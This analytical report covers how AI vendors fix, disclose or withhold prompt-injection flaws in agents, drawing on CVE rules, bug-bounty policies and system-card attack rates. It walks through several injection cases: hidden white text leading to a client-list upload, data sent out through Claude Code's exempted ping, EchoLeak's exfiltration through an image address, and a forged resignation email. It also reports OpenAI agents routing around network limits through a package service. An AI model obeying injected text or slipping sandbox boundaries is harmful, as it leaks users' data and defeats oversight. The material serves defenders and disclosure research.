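# Confidential security fixes for AI agents and what they cost shared defence

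## Agent flaws, their fixes and the channels for reporting them

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a browser, a code runner or an email account. Ordinary software around the model, called the agent harness, grants those tools and permissions and passes text in and out. Companies that sell agents often fix security flaws without telling outsiders what was wrong, which versions were affected or how the fix works. A fix released with no public notice that a security flaw existed is called a silent fix. Makers of conventional software have used a public list of known flaws for decades, and banks, hospitals and power companies warn one another of attacks in closed groups. It is not yet clear how much of either arrangement suits agents, partly because an agent can fail in a way that older software cannot.

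In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeper asks an agent to compare three suppliers' prices for office scanners. The agent is a desktop app that can open web pages, read the bookkeeper's folder of client files, and upload data to web addresses. One supplier's page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant to upload the client list to a certain address for "verification" before comparing prices. The agent uploads the list and then returns a price table, which is all the bookkeeper sees.

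### Prompt injection

A prompt injection compromised the bookkeeper's agent. In this kind of attack, an agent mistakes text it reads for an instruction and obeys it. The attacker never touched the bookkeeper's computer and need not have known that the bookkeeper existed. Anthropic likewise says in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (its published report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards) that one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach a thousand agents.

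Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the text can never run as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why language models have no equivalent. The user's request, the harness's standing instructions and the supplier's web page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, with no separate slot for commands, and the model predicts the next token. A label reading "this part is only data" just adds more tokens, which the model may or may not follow. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete cure, and that designers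 should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into using its privileges.

A second obstacle would remain even with better training. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, points out that agents need to follow some of the instructions they find. An agent learns from a web page how to call a service, or which link leads to the price list. If it ignored every instruction it read, it would be safe from the white text but would do its job badly. Somebody therefore has to supply a rule for which instructions an agent should follow, and no accepted rule exists. Even a perfect rule would not prevent a page from containing false information, such as a false address that the agent then uses in a legitimate upload.

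Attackers have moved from crude commands to persuasion. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 attack email that reads like a routine follow-up about a restructuring. In testing, the email worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

### Where a fix can sit

The vendor of the bookkeeper's agent can change the model's training, the filters that screen incoming text and outgoing actions, the permissions in the harness, or the surrounding infrastructure. Training and filters lower the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts (or of attacked tasks) in which the attacker achieves their goal. Harness permissions and infrastructure can provide guarantees, but only under certain conditions.

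*SecPO* (2026) describes the usual training recipe. The developer plants simulated injections in the data portion of many training examples and fine-tunes the model to follow only the trusted prompt, while trying to keep it as useful as before when there is no attack. This can work very well on known attacks. Gray Swan, a security firm, assembled 1,804 attacks from public competitions, and Anthropic reported that 0.4% of them succeeded against Claude Opus 5 on the first attempt and 4.8% within fifteen attempts. Gray Swan then ran a stronger automated attacker, trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test, and it succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts on Opus 5. Anthropic regards that as a stress test, since real attackers seldom know the target so well or get 200 tries. That is fair, but the rise from about 5% to about 91% shows that a low success rate for one attacker does not guarantee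 a low rate for another. The later Opus 5.5 performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

Filters check what enters and leaves the model. One might scan the supplier's page for text that looks like an instruction, and another might examine the upload before it leaves. Anthropic's scanning of incoming text greatly reduced the stronger attacker's success on Opus 5, to 18.21% of attempts, but the attacker still got through at least once in all 40 scenarios. OpenAI reports that filters that try to sort incoming text into malicious and harmless do not usually catch fully developed attacks, because spotting such an attack is as hard as spotting a lie. Filters also block harmless text. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes a test set that researchers built to measure how often this happens, made up of innocent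 prompts that contain the trigger words of an injection. A related technique marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. *AutoDojo* (2026) observes that marking and filtering both work on the surface of the text, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classes both as heuristics that cannot guarantee security.

Permissions in the harness work differently because the harness checks them without consulting the model. Suppose the harness required the bookkeeper's approval for emails but not for web uploads. The vendor can change the rule so that the harness refuses any upload to an address the bookkeeper did not supply, however persuasive the white text is. CaMeL is a more elaborate version. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives it as an example of a deterministic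 control. CaMeL turns the user's request into a small program, and the interpreter that runs it records where each piece of data came from. That record would show that the upload address came from the supplier's page, and a policy could forbid the upload on that ground.

However, the guarantee covers only the policy as written, and only the routes that pass through the check. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but its list wrongly exempted `ping`. A researcher showed that an instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and send them out in the address lookup that `ping` triggers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that limits on actions give strong guarantees but reduce flexibility. Where the rule is to ask the user, the Frontier Model Forum concedes that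 some users will click through.

Infrastructure is the outermost place to apply a fix. The bookkeeper's employer could run the agent in a sandbox (a sealed-off part of the computer) without the client folder, or allow it to connect only to listed sites. If the agent has no file to send, or nowhere to send it, the injection does little harm. These controls fail when they leave open a path that nobody thought of. During internal training and evaluations in 2026, OpenAI restricted its agents' direct connections, but the agents found that a shared service for downloading software packages would make outside requests for them. They used it to break into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to a badly drawn boundary and still prefers boundaries to trusting the model. That seems right, but it means a "guarantee" is weaker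 than it first appears, because it depends on the boundary being drawn correctly.

The term "agent flaw" covers two different problems. One is the model's general openness to persuasion. Vendors have only mitigations for this, which are changes that make an attack rarer or less harmful but may not remove the flaw. The other is a specific vulnerability, such as the unrequested upload or the exempted `ping`, which a vendor can fix permanently.

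### Fixes on the vendor's servers and fixes that users install

If the vendor retrains the model or adds a filter, it can deliver the fix to every user at once, because both run on its own servers. If it changes the upload rule in the desktop app, the bookkeeper gets the fix only after installing the new version. Anyone still on the old version remains vulnerable to the white text.

The debate over publishing software flaws is usually about people who have not updated their software. A notice tells them to update, but it also tells attackers that some users are still vulnerable. Silence protects these users less than it might seem, since an attacker can compare the old and new copies of the app and work out what changed. When the fix is made on the server, users have nothing to update and attackers have no copies to compare. The people who still have an interest in disclosure are outsiders,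 such as the bookkeeper whose client list was leaked last month and the makers of other agents that may have the same flaw.

Many products fall between the two. A firm may build its own harness on another company's model, in which case repairs to the model arrive automatically but repairs to the harness code do not. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report AI flaws, reports that developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location to repair a flaw. Of these details, most reporting forms collect only the model's name. Identifying which versions have a flaw can be hard for an agent, though it is easy for a desktop app.

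### What a vendor can disclose

A vendor that has repaired the upload flaw could publish any of the following, from least to most.

| What the vendor publishes | In the bookkeeper's case | Who could use it | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a flaw existed | The app had a data-leak flaw | Customers deciding whether to check their logs | A hint about where to look |
| Affected versions | Every version before 2.4 | Administrators who must update; investigators dating a leak | A way to pick out users still open to attack |
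| How the flaw works | Uploads skipped the approval step | Other vendors checking their own agents | A method to try on other products |
| How the fix works | The harness refuses addresses the user did not supply | Other vendors copying the repair; outside testers looking for gaps | A specific defence to design around |
| Test data and remaining attack success rate | The poisoned pages used in testing, and how often they still work | Buyers comparing products; researchers repeating the test | Ready-made attacks, and an idea of how many tries to budget |

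Explaining how the flaw works helps both defenders and attackers, perhaps more so for agents than for most software, because an attack that works on one model can work on others. Gray Swan chose its benchmark attacks because they worked on several models. Some browser attacks that Anthropic's testers wrote against Claude Opus 4.7 also succeeded on newer Claude models once the testers had switched the safeguards off. A vendor that explains the white-text trick in detail therefore informs both its rivals' security teams and the people attacking those rivals.

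How much a description of a fix helps an attacker plausibly depends on where in the system the fix is applied. Parameterised queries remain effective even though how they work is widely known. A rule against uploads to unlisted addresses should remain just as effective after publication, provided there is no way around it. Publication is riskier for a filter, because someone who knows what it looks for can prepare an adaptive attack, one redesigned to beat that specific defence.

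Test results need detail before anyone can use them. With incoming text scanned, 2.05% of attempts by Gray Swan's earlier, weaker attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1, but the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and succeeded at least once in 18 of them. Detail in the same system card also exposes a fault in the defences. When a filter for cyber misuse trips, Fable 5.1 passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker and no scanning, every successful attack went through the older model, and none succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Another developer planning a similar fallback would want to know that, and presumably an attacker would too.

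### From private report to public record

Conventional software has an established process for sharing much of this information, called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, who gets time to fix it before the details are published. The upload flaw would go through this process roughly as follows.

1. A researcher notices that the app uploads files unasked and writes privately to the vendor's security team, with steps to reproduce the flaw.
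2. The team reproduces it, judges how serious it is and works out which versions have it.
3. Researcher and vendor agree an embargo, a period in which those who know of the flaw keep it private. Ninety days is a common limit. If other companies' products share the faulty code, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can bring them in under the same embargo.
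4. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation allowed to assign numbers in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list within a stated scope, reserves a number for the flaw. Many large vendors are CNAs for their own products.
5. The vendor writes the patch and tests it.
6. On the agreed day the vendor releases version 2.4 with an advisory, a public notice of the flaw, the affected versions and what users should do. The CNA publishes the CVE record, a public entry that ties the number to the product, its affected versions, a short description of the flaw and a link to further detail.
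7. Security scanners pick up the record, compare it with the software on each machine and flag the bookkeeper's laptop.

The public record states that a flaw existed and which versions had it, usually with a line or two on how it works. It does not have to describe the fix, and it has no standard place for an attack success rate. The scheme also assumes that a product has version numbers, which is one reason people disagree about which agent flaws belong in it. The embargo risks rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds the same flaw before the patch is out.

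An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a membership body through which firms in one sector share threat information. It does not need a public record to do this. If a bank that uses the same agent notices a client list leaving its network, it can send its ISAC the address of the poisoned page, the address that received the file and a short account of what happened. Analysts check the report against others, typically remove the bank's name, and add a colour code that limits how far recipients may share it, from red (the named recipients only) to clear (anyone). Other members can then block both addresses and search their logs before the vendor has a patch. The bookkeeper's employer does not belong to an ISAC, so it does not receive the warning.

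Channels for reporting AI flaws are patchier. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security coordinators and incident databases. Eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but recipients did not pass reports on by default. A researcher whose white text fools four companies' agents has to tell all four, on forms that range from 7 to 53 fields. Longpre and colleagues built a system that lets a reporter send one report to several recipients. This would spread word of the flaw, but each vendor would still decide what to publish about its fix.

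None of these procedures determines which of the disclosable items would help other defenders more than attackers. An account of the upload flaw might save a second vendor weeks of searching, or it might produce attacker uplift (added ability or speed for attackers) against a product that vendor has not yet repaired. Whether it helps defenders more depends on how quickly each side can act on the information and how likely the attackers were to find the flaw without it.

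## What AI companies publish and withhold about their fixes

A vendor can't publish anything about a flaw that an outsider found until it receives the report, and more than a third of AI companies offer no way to send one. Companies that accept reports may still publish little about what they fixed, and the figures that the largest developers release are hard to compare.

### Which flaws vendors agree to hear about

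Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the reporting policies of 264 companies whose products depend substantially on AI. They drew the companies from nine product lists from the research firm Gartner and counted each company once. They looked for each company's policy in the standard file where websites post security contacts, on the main bug bounty platforms (which pay researchers for reporting flaws) and on the wider web.

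Researchers found no reporting channel at 96 of the 264 companies (36%), and 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Among developers of the underlying models, 48% mentioned AI and 8% had no channel. Sellers of data science platforms did worst, with 68% lacking a channel.

Piao and colleagues also report that prompt injection was in scope 71% of the time and jailbreaking, in which the user talks the model out of its own safety rules, 27% of the time. These percentages are shares of the mentions of each attack, not of the 48 policies that mention AI. Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of 14 mentions, and jailbreaking in 3 of 11. So at most 10 of the 264 vendors, under 4%, expressly invited reports of prompt injection, the main attack on agents.

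Vendors are probably more open to such reports than this suggests. They accepted 91% of the flaws that their policies defined by the harm done, such as one customer reading another's data. The bookkeeper's leaked client list might well qualify under such a definition, even if the policy never mentioned prompt injection. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, had a policy that did not mention AI flaws, yet it patched and published an advisory about a prompt injection that let attackers run code of their choice.

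Vendors that excluded AI problems often argued that they could not fix them. Google says in its policy that fully mitigating jailbreaks may not be feasible, and that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. OpenAI argued that model safety problems are not separate flaws that it can fix directly. This roughly follows the distinction between a model's general openness to persuasion and a specific vulnerability, such as an upload that skips approval. But a researcher who finds a reliable new way to persuade an agent may have no formal place to report it.

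Piao and colleagues sorted the 264 vendors into three profiles.

| Profile | Vendors | What the vendors do |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | Tell researchers how to report AI flaws. Nine, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encourage reports. Another 29 mostly just list what they accept. Eight, including OpenAI, send AI problems to a separate channel that pays nothing. |
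| Silent | 115 (44%) | Accept security reports under policies that do not address AI |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | Offer no channel (96 vendors) or refuse AI reports (7 vendors) |

The label "restrictive" is slightly misleading, since 93% of that group had no channel. Many may be young companies that have not set one up. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, because the 46 proactive vendors and the 7 that refuse AI reports total 53, while the researchers counted only 48 policies that mention AI.

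A policy can also limit what researchers may publish after reporting a flaw. Piao and colleagues found guidelines on disclosure in 56% of the policies that mentioned AI and 50% of those that did not, but they recorded only whether the guidelines existed, not what they allowed. A policy that lets researchers publish after ninety days would count the same as one that forbids publication without written consent, so the study cannot show how far vendors' terms explain why agent flaws go unpublished. Legal risk may also discourage some researchers from publishing, since only 18% of the policies that did not mention AI offered any protection from legal action, compared with 67% of those that did.

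These policies mainly cover the reports vendors receive, so a vendor could accept and pay for every report but publish nothing. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 public AI incidents and warned that the incident database may miss technical flaws, partly because vendors fix some of them quietly.

### What agent developers document

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined what developers publish about particular products. Searches with language models produced 95 candidates, of which 30 met the criteria at the end of 2025. These were 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating office work. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change things through its tools and handle loosely worded tasks. It also had to be prominent (for instance, by having a developer worth at least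 $1 billion) and usable by the public for general purposes without programming.

The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, covering its origins, the company's accountability, technical design, autonomy, interaction with other systems, and safety. They used public documents and demos and did not test the agents' behaviour. A second annotator checked every entry. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries for their agents, but only four developers offered substantive comments.

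Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). Gaps were much more common in the eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 entries (56%) were empty. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer had published no internal safety results. The researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 agents and could document it for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. By contrast, 18 of the 30 had a bug bounty or another programme for reporting flaws.

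Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study in the same paper gives the number as two.) The others had only documents about the underlying model, or nothing. Many flaws are in the harness, so even a thorough card for the bookkeeper's model could omit the upload that skipped approval.

Eight agents had known security incidents or reported concerns. Security researchers or affected parties had already made these problems public, so the count does not show how many developers disclosed flaws. An agent without known incidents might be secure, little studied or quietly repaired. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, and was also one of the eight with known problems.

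### Why one company's attack rate cannot be set beside another's

Developers publish most of their numbers about prompt injection in system cards. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared what four companies had released. The table gives one result for each company.

| Company and product | Where the test took place | Attacker | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser, 129 environments | Adaptive, with ten tries per environment | 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
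| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connectors, which link the model to services such as email | Attacks that OpenAI already knew | Robustness score of 0.963 |
| Google, Gemini 3 | Not given | Not given | Increased resistance, with no rate |
| Meta, LlamaFirewall | AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 tasks | Attacks from the benchmark | Success fell from 17.6% to 1.75% with the defence on |

VentureBeat also wrote that Meta had no system card for a closed model, but this overlooks Muse Spark, the model behind the Meta AI assistant. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledges that the model is susceptible to adaptive prompt injection when it acts as an agent. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers such attacks in its red-team results, which come from testers who play the attacker. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Advanced AI*, Meta promised that its safety reports would explain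 "where our evaluations fell short, and how we closed those gaps", which, taken literally, commits it to describing fixes as well as test scores.

The 31.5% figure for Opus 4.8 can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.963 for GPT-5.5, because the tests differ in several ways, any one of which can change the result greatly. If OpenAI's score is the share of attacks that failed, then 3.7% succeeded, but that doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is more than eight times as safe as Opus 4.8.

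Gray Swan's two tests of Opus 5 suggested that the choice of attacker matters most. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 shows a similar gap between known and new attacks. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, the Sol and Terra versions scored 1.000, the maximum, against known attacks on connectors. OpenAI then tried attacks from GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find prompt injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported in August 2026 that GPT-Red's attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 3.32% against Terra. Results can also differ widely between adaptive attackers. On one set of scenarios, OpenAI found that GPT-Red beat the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases and human red-teamers beat it in 13%, so a company that tested only with people could honestly publish a much lower attack success rate.

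Attack success rates also depend on the setting. Anthropic reported that 7.03% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, less than a quarter of the browser rate. Anthropic later noted that turning off the model's extended reasoning in the browser lowered the rate without safeguards from 31.5% to 17.8%. Safeguards reduced it to 0.5%, but VentureBeat points out that these come with Anthropic's own products, so a firm that builds its own agent through Anthropic's programming interface does not get them.

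Companies also count successes differently. The 31.5% is a share of attempts, so it could mean that every attempt worked in about a third of the environments, or that about three in ten worked in each of them. Other results give the chance of at least one success within a certain number of tries, which rises quickly with more tries. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan benchmark in which attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

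Gray Swan's benchmark also allows a fairer comparison, because it covered several companies' models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse on it than Opus 4.5, with attack rates as high as 92%. Without a common test, the company that attacks its own product hardest tends to look the least safe. VentureBeat advises buyers to treat a missing rate as a sign that nobody has tested the product. That is a sensible rule for purchasing, although a vendor may have tested its product and withheld the result.

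### What newer system cards add

Comparisons within one company are more informative, as long as the test stays the same. On the browser test without safeguards, Anthropic's attack success rate with extended reasoning fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5. With safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The similarity between Opus 5's 3.70%, GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77% and the 3.7% implied by GPT-5.5's score isn't meaningful, because the three numbers come from different tests.

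Capability does not seem to explain Anthropic's improvement. Sonnet 5, a smaller model, had a rate of 0.93% on the same browser test with extended reasoning, while the more powerful Mythos 5 had 29.7%. Something in how Anthropic built or trained these models presumably accounts for the thirtyfold difference. Another developer would learn much more from knowing what it was than from the rates.

Developers sometimes report that a new model is worse. Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.8 was easier to attack in coding than Opus 4.7. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, credits the company for disclosing this but doubts that safeguards close the gap, because they are a patch applied at deployment. OpenAI published GPT-5.5's score of 0.963 next to its predecessor's 0.998 without calling the change a regression. If the scores are shares of attacks resisted, the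 share that succeeded rose from 0.2% to 3.7%.

In an earlier comparison, VentureBeat noted that Anthropic had stopped reporting direct prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker, starting with the Opus 4.6 system card. Anthropic argued that attacks hidden in outside material are the bigger danger to businesses. That is reasonable, but the change makes it harder to follow progress from year to year.

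Revisions to the cards are another possible source of information about fixes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a public change log, which lists edits on 9 September that clarified how the company tested alignment. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its cards, gives a single date for each recent card, such as 13 October 2026 for Gemini 4 Argon, with no description of what changed. A log like OpenAI's is more helpful, but it only tracks changes to the document, and a company can retrain a filter or tighten a permission without editing the system card.

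### OpenAI's account of the Atlas fix

OpenAI gave a fuller account of one fix in December 2025. Its ChatGPT Atlas browser has an agent mode that can click, type and use the websites where the user is logged in. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI publicly announced a security update after an internal search found a new class of prompt injections, though it described some parts in more detail than others.

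| What a vendor can disclose | What OpenAI published | What OpenAI left out |
|---|---|---|
| That a flaw existed | Its automated attacker had found a new class of attacks | The number of attacks, and what set the class apart |
| Affected versions | All Atlas users had received a retrained model | Which earlier versions were vulnerable, and for how long |
| How the flaw works | One example, with a demonstration | The other attacks |
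| How the fix works | Training against successful attacks, along with stronger safeguards | Which safeguards changed, and how |
| Test data and remaining attack success rate | Nothing | Success rates before and after the update |

In the published example, an attacker sends the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email and follows its instructions, sending the chief executive a resignation in the user's name. OpenAI said it shared the demonstration to help users and researchers understand such attacks.

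The post gives more detail about how OpenAI finds attacks. The company trained a language model to attack the browser agent, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding. The attacking model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before finalizing it. Some of the resulting attacks led the agent through dozens or even hundreds of steps. OpenAI then trained the agent on the attacks that had succeeded against it, and used the records to look for weaknesses in its monitoring and other safeguards.

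Another large developer could copy this method, but it would have to find its own attacks. A small firm that builds a harness on someone else's model would struggle to do so. OpenAI attributes its advantage to full access to its models, close knowledge of its defences and large amounts of computing power, and a small firm probably has only the knowledge of its own defences. If the firm uses an OpenAI model, it may benefit from better training in later versions, but it would still not know which safeguards to change in its own software.

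OpenAI gives an explicit security reason for withholding only one thing from outside users, the agent's full reasoning. It says that access to this reasoning gives its internal attacking model an "asymmetric advantage" over outside attackers. This is plausible, because outsiders who see only that an injection failed must guess why, whereas the reasoning can show whether the agent recognised the injection or got distracted. But the post doesn't compare the model's results with and without the reasoning, so the size of the advantage is unclear. Hiding the reasoning also handicaps independent researchers who want to report flaws.

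The argument does not explain the other omissions. The attack's success rate before and after the update would reveal no reasoning or attack text. It might help attackers estimate how many tries to plan for, but it would also show whether the update had worked. The dates of exposure would be even more useful to someone whose agent had sent a strange email the month before, and they would have been little help to attackers because every user had already been updated.

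### Google's separate accounts, and reasons for withholding

Google explains some of its fixes outside its model cards. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) introduced a white paper on how the company had made Gemini 2.5 its most secure model family up to that point. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes a layered strategy for its products that includes threat analysis, red-teaming, adversarial training (training on attacks) and model hardening. From this list, other vendors can see which methods Google considers worth combining, but not how much each one contributes. The Gemini 2.5 paper also cannot supply the missing rates for Gemini 3, for which VentureBeat found only improvements relative to earlier versions.

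Companies seldom explain in general terms why they omit information, but Anthropic did so in passing in its system card for Opus 5. It had another of its models, Mythos 5, compare a draft of the alignment chapter with internal records, and it printed the instructions in the card. In them, Anthropic wrote that it did not want to disclose commercially sensitive information, draw undue attention to ways of misusing the model, or publish claims it could not yet support. Mythos 5 judged the draft honest but found two main shortfalls. The draft did not cover how Opus 5 behaved when directing other agents, and it understated how often the model later retracted confident claims. Anthropic revised the chapter in response.

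That review concerned alignment, not security fixes, and one Anthropic model checking a document about another is hardly independent. Still, it shows why outsiders have difficulty interpreting an omission. A reader could have mistaken the missing material on directing other agents for secrecy, but Anthropic said it had not yet included such settings in its analysis.

Public documents also miss anything a company shares in private. Ten of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied ran bounty programmes whose scope only invited researchers could see. Staufer and colleagues marked a field "None found" when they found no public information, and "None" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist. The same caution applies to fixes, because OpenAI's post would look the same whether it sent the unpublished Atlas attacks to other browser makers or to nobody.

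## Which AI agent flaws enter the public CVE list

When OpenAI announced its Atlas fix in December 2025, its own rules already made a CVE record for the flaw unlikely. More than 530 organisations, including software vendors, research groups and national agencies, can assign CVE numbers, according to Government Executive (2026). The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* give a vendor that is a CNA the first opportunity to number flaws in its own products. Whether an agent flaw enters the list therefore depends largely on what the agent's maker counts as a vulnerability.

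### OpenAI's rules for its own products

OpenAI (2025) published its CVE assignment policy on 20 November, a month before the Atlas announcement. The policy covers technical flaws that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, its data or the software it distributes, but other clauses narrow this scope considerably.

| Subject | OpenAI's rule | If the bookkeeper's agent were an OpenAI product |
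|---|---|---|
| Who found the flaw | Covers flaws discovered outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes | A researcher's report of the upload flaw would count. The same finding by OpenAI's testers would not. |
| Model safety | Excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations, policy bypasses and similar behaviour | A new way to persuade the model would probably not count |
| Where the software runs | Generally numbers flaws in distributed software and generally does not number server-side ones | A faulty upload rule in the desktop app would count, but the same rule on a server generally would not |
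| Seriousness | Covers only exploitable and important flaws | A leaked client list would presumably qualify |
| Type of repair | Excludes defence-in-depth fixes, misconfigurations and informational findings | An extra filter on incoming web pages would probably not count |

Several clauses rule out the Atlas flaw. OpenAI's internal attacker found it, which would have been enough on its own to exclude it. The main repair was also a retrained model, and users had nothing to install.

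There is a reasonable case for the server-side rule, since an administrator can't patch OpenAI's servers and may not want alerts about them. The rule on internal findings is harder to justify by users' needs, because a flaw in the desktop app exposes the bookkeeper equally whoever found it. GitLab, which runs a platform for software developers, does assign CVE numbers to flaws its own staff find. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a listing of prompt injection records, includes a July 2026 record in which GitLab credits its own employee with finding a flaw in its AI code review. As vendors get better at attacking their own agents, the rule on internal findings will exclude a growing share of the flaws they fix.

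OpenAI's policy doesn't mention prompt injection by name. If an agent follows instructions hidden in white text and uploads a client list, this is both unwanted model behaviour, which the policy excludes, and a breach of confidentiality, which it covers, so OpenAI could classify it either way.

Reports about model safety go to channels other than the CVE list. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes general jailbreaks, such as those that make a model use rude language, but may reward reports of other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have discrete fixes. Paying a reward does not create a public record.

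When a flaw qualifies, OpenAI often reserves a CVE number once it confirms the problem. It asks the researcher to stay silent until it has a solution or "sufficient mitigation", and then agrees a disclosure date. Its CVE records link to advisories on its trust portal.

### Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Amazon

Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026. *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) describes its scope as software, services and open-source projects that Anthropic develops, maintains or distributes. Because the scope includes services, Anthropic can assign CVE numbers to flaws in hosted Claude, a type of flaw that OpenAI's policy would generally leave out. However, the scope doesn't commit Anthropic to numbering every prompt injection it repairs, or the ones its own testers find.

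Other organisations were assigning CVE numbers to Anthropic's flaws before then. sec-certs' *CVE-2026-35021* (2026) dates one record, for Claude Code and Anthropic's kit for building agents, to 6 April 2026. Radical Notion's *Anthropic Vulnerabilities* counts 39 published records for Anthropic products, including one for a flaw that attackers are known to have exploited. CVELogic's *openai CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List* shows two for OpenAI. The counts are hard to compare because the trackers match products differently, and a vendor can have more records because it has more flaws, attracts more researchers or publishes more readily. One of OpenAI's two records, from July 2025, concerns Operator, a hosted agent. It predates the policy that would generally exclude server-side flaws.

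Before AI agents, cloud services had already raised the question of whether flaws fixed on a vendor's own servers should get CVE numbers. Vendors had usually assigned a number to a cloud flaw only if customers had to act. In June 2024, Microsoft decided to assign CVE numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services even if it had already fixed the flaws and customers had nothing to do.

CVE-2025-32711, known as EchoLeak, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can search an employee's email and files. Researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it could retrieve that email, obey it and put confidential data into the address of an image. Loading the image sent the data out, without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw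 on its servers and then published a CVE record in June 2025. In the record, Microsoft described the flaw in one sentence, as command injection in Copilot that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Other vendors learned from the researchers how the attack worked.

Microsoft assigns CVE numbers to at least some agent flaws, including ones that need no action from customers. Google Cloud made a similar promise in November 2024 for its own critical flaws. That promise covers Google's cloud platform, and it is unclear how Google would handle a prompt injection in Gemini.

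In November 2026 Amazon assigned a CVE number to a flaw in Kiro Web, its hosted coding environment, even though it rated the flaw high, below the "critical" threshold. The record is in *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a listing by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. It gives the affected period, 18 May to 30 October 2026, instead of version numbers. According to the record, customers don't need to do anything. Dates work just as well as version numbers, and are probably more useful to someone investigating an old leak. This answers a common practical objection to numbering flaws in hosted agents, that the agents have no versions.

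### The pilot for flaws that AI companies find in other software

OpenAI and Anthropic also have a second, temporary CNA role, easily confused with the first. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported in August that the CVE programme had let both companies assign CVE numbers to flaws their models find in certain software. The programme was already struggling to handle the volume of AI-generated reports. Callahan describes Anthropic's July designation as a response to those reports, but the scope quoted there covers Anthropic's own products.

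The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the terms for an initial six months. One sentence describes the aim as directing research at "frontier labs' products and applications", which could suggest that the companies must examine their own agents. The detailed requirements, however, are about how to deal with other suppliers:

- If the supplier is itself a CNA, the AI company must not assign a number.
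- If the product's security policy names another CNA, the AI company should work with that CNA where possible.
- If the supplier is not a CNA, it can choose one. The AI company may publish a record itself after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

The companies must also have a person validate findings, notify suppliers before publishing and propose a fix where feasible.

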